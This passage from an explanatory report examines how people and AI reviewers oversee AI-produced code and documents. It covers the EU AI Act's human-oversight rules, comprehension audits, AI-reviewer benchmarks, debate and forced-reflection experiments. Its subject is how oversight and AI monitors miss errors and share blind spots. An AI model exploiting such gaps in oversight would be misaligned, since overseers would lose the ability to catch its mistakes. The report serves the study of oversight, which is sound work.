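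The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. They calculated the increase in output using only the data for the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months.

| | Earlier in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Proposed changes that were merged | 91% | 85% |
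| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. As in the open-source projects, people seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed criticism.

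Developers made more reverts, which are changes that cancel an earlier change, but reverts fell slightly as a share of the total. The merge rate dropped six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They add that it is weak evidence about quality because the company had changed how it reviewed code.

They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards, and found that developers who used AI were busier in general but not especially busy with repairs. In the seven days after a change labelled as AI-written was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also more likely to open a change that added a feature, which isn't a sign of earlier mistakes. The estimated difference between the two effects was only 0.3 points (p = 0.78, so chance could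 easily explain it).

Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written changes. After the target was set, these changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, reached a similarly reassuring result with a different method. They took 2,275 merged changes by AI agents and 2,275 by people from open-source Python projects. To find which had introduced bugs, they searched for later changes whose descriptions contained words such as "fix" or "crash", then used an algorithm to trace the repaired code back to the change that introduced the problem.

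The study divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters. In all four, a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible. This is evidence that agents' merged changes were no more likely to cause bugs, but it doesn't show that agents program better than people, because projects mostly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, and maintainers had already rejected 23% of the agent-written changes in the wider dataset.

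### Costs that take longer to appear

These measures are good at picking up failures that someone notices quickly, such as a change that stops customers from logging in, because somebody will revert the change. They will miss a rule for paused members if nobody knows the program contains it, since no one will think to revert it.

He et al. looked for repairs for at most 14 days and counted only those the original author made in the same repository. Their figures would therefore leave out a fix that a colleague made three months later. They also found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or fixing new ones because they didn't have access to the company's list of reported problems.

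Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could count a bug only after someone had fixed it. They stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025, and about 64% of the agent-written changes in their wider dataset came from OpenAI's Codex, which had been available only since May. People therefore had six months or less to find and fix bugs in most of the AI-written code.

Structural problems take even longer to appear. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that reviewers mostly catch problems with how easily people can understand and change code. If people review less thoroughly, the harm should appear mainly as code that takes longer to modify, which wouldn't show up in a count of reverts. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the clear gains in output were also in repositories created since 2022, where poor structure has had less time to cause trouble.

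The direct evidence on these drawbacks is mixed. In earlier research, He and colleagues linked open-source projects' adoption of the coding tool Cursor to a short-term gain in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers extending code written with AI help had no more trouble than those extending code written without it.

A team may also lose its understanding of its own code, which programmers call comprehension debt. Agarwal and colleagues used 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review to build a theory of how this could happen. In their account, when people have more to review, they review less deeply, so they learn less about the code and are then less able to review the next change. This is Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applied to a programming team. The theory describes what programmers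 believe, and Agarwal and colleagues present it as claims for others to test.

The measures could have missed these possible costs, but that doesn't show the costs exist. A company that has doubled its output without reverting a larger share of it has good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence about what its code will cost to maintain in 2029.

### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

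Some laws assume that a person can supervise an AI system effectively. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
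- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Most ordinary coding assistants and business reports fall outside Article 14.

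The article requires that people be able to understand a system, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't clearly specify how much they have to understand. An overseer could have a clear manual and a stop button but too little time to review the 300 decisions she has to approve in a morning. The duty to help her remain aware of automation bias may not help much either. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues reported that training people about this bias made them less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems the aid hadn't mentioned. Two people working together did no better than one, though this doesn't rule out a benefit from separate checks like those the Act requires for remote identification.

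In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared 41 policies that required or encouraged human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks its output, and that person may get the blame if something goes wrong.

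Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

A defender of Article 14 could reply that an imperfect overseer is better than none. An official who catches a third of wrongful credit refusals helps those applicants, and she couldn't do so without the power to override the system. Green's point is still good where an agency would not have used the system without a human check. If the check catches only a third of the errors, the public is exposed to the other two-thirds because people believed the check worked.

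### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies use comprehension audits to check whether their staff understand AI-produced work. Independent auditors choose an important piece of research or code and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, where the staff spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The staff may use AI tools to find and display things, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

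Each important part needs someone present who can explain it, but no one person has to know everything. Staff need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and to know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can.

In an invented example from the paper, a team has built a system that tests many versions of an AI model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a test stops early, the leader says the system leaves that version out of the ranking. A colleague then finds in the code that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the others, so an untested version could have won. Nobody knows whether that has happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every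 change to the code.

After a failure, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team could show that it understood that work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. The staff themselves would face no penalty, partly to give them less reason to bluff.

#### How many audits a company would need

Auditors couldn't examine everything, so they would take a sample. If a share p of a company's projects would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n projects at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. If only 5% would, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the auditors would have to look for warning signs instead of picking projects at random.

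The formula assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If audits did so only 60% of the time, 17 of them would still find at least one failure about 94% of the time in the first case. The sample can therefore reveal a widespread problem, but it provides little information about any project the auditors didn't pick.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of at least 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours on it and the company's staff would spend 150, not counting the time to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access. That comes to about 45 auditor hours per audit, and the auditors would need to be experts in the field. That much expert time may be reasonable for a company training the most advanced AI models, but a chain of gyms couldn't justify it for a weekly report.

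#### What a pass would prove

No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. Their pilot would measure whether auditors agree with each other and whether the meetings are practical. If everyone passed, the result could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access might hesitate to fail anyone.

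Staff might review work better simply because they expect an audit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But staff might also focus on whatever auditors tend to ask about.

People can also understand work without catching its flaws. Earlier experiments showed that people often understand AI-written code poorly, but they did not show how many more errors people would catch if they understood it better. In another of the paper's invented examples, an engineer's analysis is wrong, but she passes the audit because she can explain what she did and recognises the weakness when the auditor asks about it. To find out whether she would have caught the mistake unprompted, the company would need to plant flaws in her ordinary work and count how many she finds.

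## Tools and working methods that help reviewers

The gym manager has two hours to review 20 weekly reports, and several methods could help her. An AI reviewer could look for errors before she starts reading. She could compare each report with a written description of what a correct one must contain. She could also arrange her review so that she can't approve a report before she has thought about it. These methods address different difficulties, so one that catches wrong percentages may not help with paused members.

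### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model asked to criticise a piece of work. OpenAI built CriticGPT for short pieces of code, but current AI reviewers can search a whole program, run it and look things up.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CRBugBench to test whether AI reviewers could replace human ones. Its public part has 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each introducing a bug that people later fixed. In half the cases, a human reviewer noticed the bug before the project merged the change. In the rest, someone noticed it only afterwards. The AI reviewer receives the change and the program as it stood at the time, and lists its comments in order of severity. It isn't told that there is a bug.

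The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5. Its top five comments included the known bug in 79.6% of cases where people had caught it before merging and 64.2% of cases where they had caught it afterwards, an average of 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, averaged 47.7%. A review with Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private codebases at one company. This was partly because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. To find the rest, a reviewer needed to know about other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

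When AI reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. They opened that file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some accepted the programmer's account of what the code did without checking it. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it.

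#### Why human-found bugs are an incomplete yardstick

CRBugBench includes only bugs that people eventually found. Suppose a program has ten bugs and people have found six of them. An AI reviewer that catches four of those six and one of the other four would score 67% on a benchmark like this, though it caught only half the bugs. The score could also be too low, if AI reviewers are good at finding bugs that people overlook. And comments that don't match the known bug don't affect the score, so a valuable extra finding counts the same as a false alarm.

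Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers catch 50% of the bugs alone and 82.1% together with the best AI reviewer. The 50% results from the researchers choosing equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed. The 82.1% adds the 64.2% of missed bugs that the AI reviewer caught. It assumes that people would review as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one, which research on automation bias gives reason to doubt. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and they saved no time.

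#### The planted errors that every system missed

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers instead of relying on errors that people had found. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and every exclusion, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan that researchers file in advance). Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

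Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 identified a planted error. Some of the others may have been right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but the manager wouldn't have time to go through 51 comments on every report. Litvak also checked only some of his planted errors by hand.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the study of errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, measured false alarms using clean copies of the papers. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most systems, and mistaken criticisms of the mathematics were the main source. So a system can catch a large share of errors without raising many false alarms, at least when the errors are as objective as a wrong sign or a misquoted figure.

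#### What scientists thought of AI reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 Nature-family papers. The strictest measure was the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about as well as the top-rated human. However, the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of a paper, while people could list as many minor points as they liked, which may have lowered the human average.

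About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 81.8% of these were correct. The AI reviewers also read the authors' code, which one scientist admitted they don't do regularly because it takes so long.

The scientists' comments describe the AI reviewers' characteristic mistakes. The three most common were:

- Ignoring the norms of the field (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep that material internal.
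- Making demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46 comments).
- Reporting that something was missing when it was there (37 comments). Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction and gave an equation for it.

In the first two cases, the criticism might be fair for another paper but is wrong for this one. So an AI reviewer, like a fussy human one, can report a defensible choice as an error.

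#### Letting an AI reviewer decide

When an AI reviewer only lists criticisms, a person still has to decide whether to accept the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers that had to approve or reject code themselves. The study used 90 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

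The best combination, Opus at high effort, still approved 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.7, so it leaned strongly towards approval. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, using this reviewer raises the share of approved patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. Shen and Zhang work for a company that uses AI reviewers in its own product, though these results do little to promote such reviewers.

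#### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps little if it misses the same errors as the first. The Nature-family study paired each criticism by one reviewer with each criticism by another, and 20.9% of the AI pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3.4% of the human pairs. AI models are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they may lack the same specialist knowledge and be misled by the same comments.

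Running the same model again helps even less. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews and got the same verdict every time. Litvak ran general-purpose models three times on the same papers and found no additional errors. But combining models from different companies raised the total from 71 errors to 91, so the errors they miss overlap only partly.

A reviewer can also have the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the work. If both learned a trade convention wrongly, the reviewer will confirm the mistake, as Claude did when it described the swapped fuel reserves as the official figures.

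### Tests written before the work

Suppose the manager wants a program that counts cancellations and treats members who move between the chain's gyms "sensibly". If she waits until she has the program, she will have to read it and form an opinion. She could instead begin by inventing one member who moves:

| Member | Gym | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | North | 3 January | 10 June |
| Dana | South | 10 June | |

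She decides that the chain has not lost Dana, so the program should print zero cancellations for June. This gives her a test she can check in a second without reading any code, rather than a vague judgement about whether the program is sensible. Writing the test first also lets her settle the question before she sees an answer that could influence her.

A program can pass this test by ignoring a departure whenever the same person joins another gym that day. If Dana waits until 12 June to join South, that program counts her departure as a cancellation. The manager never thought about gaps, so no test covers them, and her test doesn't cover paused members either.

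Ordinary tests miss more bugs than Zietsman's, which targeted bugs he had planted. Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of the AI-written patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests fail a stronger set of tests that other researchers developed.

Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Shen and colleagues reclassified seven "wrong" patches as correct because the tests required details that nobody had asked for, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. An AI model classified 32 of the 55 remaining "wrong" patches as failing tests for behaviour that the original request did not require. Some of the AI reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been correct approvals of defensible alternatives.

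If the manager asks the AI system to write the tests after it has written the program, the tests may contain the same assumptions as the program, which will then pass. Aporia's yes-or-no questions are one way to get the decisions from the user first. None of these studies compared people who wrote tests beforehand with people who reviewed without them, so the size of the benefit to human reviewers is unknown.

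### Debate between models

A single report presents the case for its own conclusion. Other analyses give the reader something to compare it with, as they did for the novice analysts in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, and an opposing argument can do the same. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

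*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

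Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Their accuracy was 51.3% before the questioning and 48.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The debate helped, but 57.6% is only a little better than guessing between two answers. Accuracy was higher when the researchers combined the votes of several people who had read debates, giving more weight to the more confident votes. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further, much as meeting did not help Panko's spreadsheet groups.

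*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19. The benefits were clearest for people who already held mainstream views, and debate made sceptics less overconfident. Earlier results are more mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't fully read, but later experiments found a benefit when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

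All of these questions had a right answer, but the best way to count paused members depends on the gym. The manager could ask one model to argue that paused members have stayed and another to argue that they have left, and this might show her what the choice affects. But the model that argues better wouldn't necessarily be defending the rule that suits her gym, and she would first have to realise that there was a choice to make.

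### Explanations, uncertainty and forced reflection

Explanations can make people less careful when reviewing an AI system's answers, even though they give the reader reasons to examine. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on the system's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions. Sources and contradictions give the reader something to check, while a fluent, consistent explanation may only make the answer sound better.

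Highlighting uncertain passages could direct a reviewer's limited time to the right places, depending on what the highlights mark. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds with 30 programmers who were using AI-written code. Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability was no better than no highlighting. When the highlights marked the words that programmers were most likely to edit, people finished sooner and made more targeted edits. A model can give a high probability to a choice that is wrong for this user, so highlights based on probability would probably leave the rule for paused members unmarked.

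Another approach is to interrupt people and make them think, using what researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, one of these functions made people give their own answer before they saw the AI system's. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most.

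Committing to an answer first doesn't guarantee good judgement. Carro and colleagues' participants all chose a statement before they heard any argument, and those with a single adviser still did no better afterwards. Since everyone chose first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without doing so. It is also impractical for the manager to write her own report before she reads the AI system's, but she can predict one result, as she did with the February peak.

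#### Questions about a plan's assumptions

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forced reflection on longer work. 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans for five writing tasks and the drafts that followed them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

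Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, choosing from options that an AI model had written. A second group considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for signs that the person had noticed the error.

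The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But the assumptions group did not do significantly better than the group with no exercise, so the study is only weak evidence that looking for assumptions helps. It is better evidence that the wrong kind of question can be a waste of time, and that doing both exercises is no better than doing one.

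Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but the other kind had better results. A company that chose its review tools by asking staff which they liked could easily pick the less effective one.

### Errors, mismatches and defensible alternatives

The experiments mostly measured whether people or models caught errors, so the last two columns of this table are based more on how each aid works than on direct measurements.

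| Aid | Errors | Context mismatches | Defensible alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | Catches many that are visible in the work, but few omissions | Weak unless someone tells it about the user's circumstances | May report them as errors |
| Tests written first | Catch the errors they cover | Catch those the user thought to specify | May reject them if the tests are too strict |
| Debate | Helps human judges choose between two clear answers | Useful only if the debaters know the circumstances | Can set out the case for each option |
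| Explanations | Can make wrong answers more convincing | Help if they mention the assumption | Help if they mention that there was a choice |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Depends on what the highlights mark | Misses choices the model is sure about | Could mark some choices |
| Questions about assumptions | Some evidence of benefit over "what if" questions | Can prompt the user to supply missing facts | Can reveal that there was a choice |

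An AI reviewer would help more with mismatches if the manager gave it a page of facts about her business, including the April price cut and how her accountants treat paused members. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend giving AI reviewers written knowledge about the project. Writing that page takes time, but she can use it for all 20 reports.

Human reviewers may also be better at judging structure. In CRBugBench, people were relatively better than AI reviewers at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs. The manager could therefore leave checking the arithmetic to an AI reviewer and spend her own time on the report's assumptions and anything she would find hard to change.

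### Who checks the checker

If the manager relies on an AI reviewer to check a report, she needs a reason to trust that reviewer. Having a second AI reviewer check the first leaves her with the same problem. Researchers face it too. Yang and colleagues used three AI models to decide whether a comment matched a known bug, then compared the models' decisions with their own on 40 reviews. The agreement was almost perfect, but the sample was small.

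One reply is that an unreliable checker can still be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes from the other checkers. The results on shared blind spots suggest that this is only partly true of AI reviewers from different companies.

Reviewers can also check a model's work against calculations and sources instead of relying on another model's opinion. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested a system called Skepthical, which runs calculations in code, checks equations with algebra software and retrieves the papers that an author cites. It caught 46.7% of the planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the other models seemed to know the literature better. A calculation isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, but somebody still has to choose the right calculation.

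A third reply is that the manager doesn't have to trust an AI reviewer's criticisms, because she can check each one. If it reports that a percentage on page two doesn't match the spreadsheet, she can compare them. But when it finds nothing wrong, she has no criticism to check, so she has to know how often it misses errors.

Another AI model is not a dependable final judge. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models weaker than the debaters, the results varied by model. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

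She can, however, test how well the AI reviewer catches errors. Yang and colleagues recommend that software teams build their own benchmarks from bugs in their own history. The manager could plant 20 errors in old reports and count how many the reviewer finds. Even if it finds all 20, she can't conclude that it is perfect, since a reviewer that misses 14% of such errors would still find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). She would also need to delete some information, such as the warning that prices changed in April, because a reviewer that catches every wrong number may still overlook a missing sentence.
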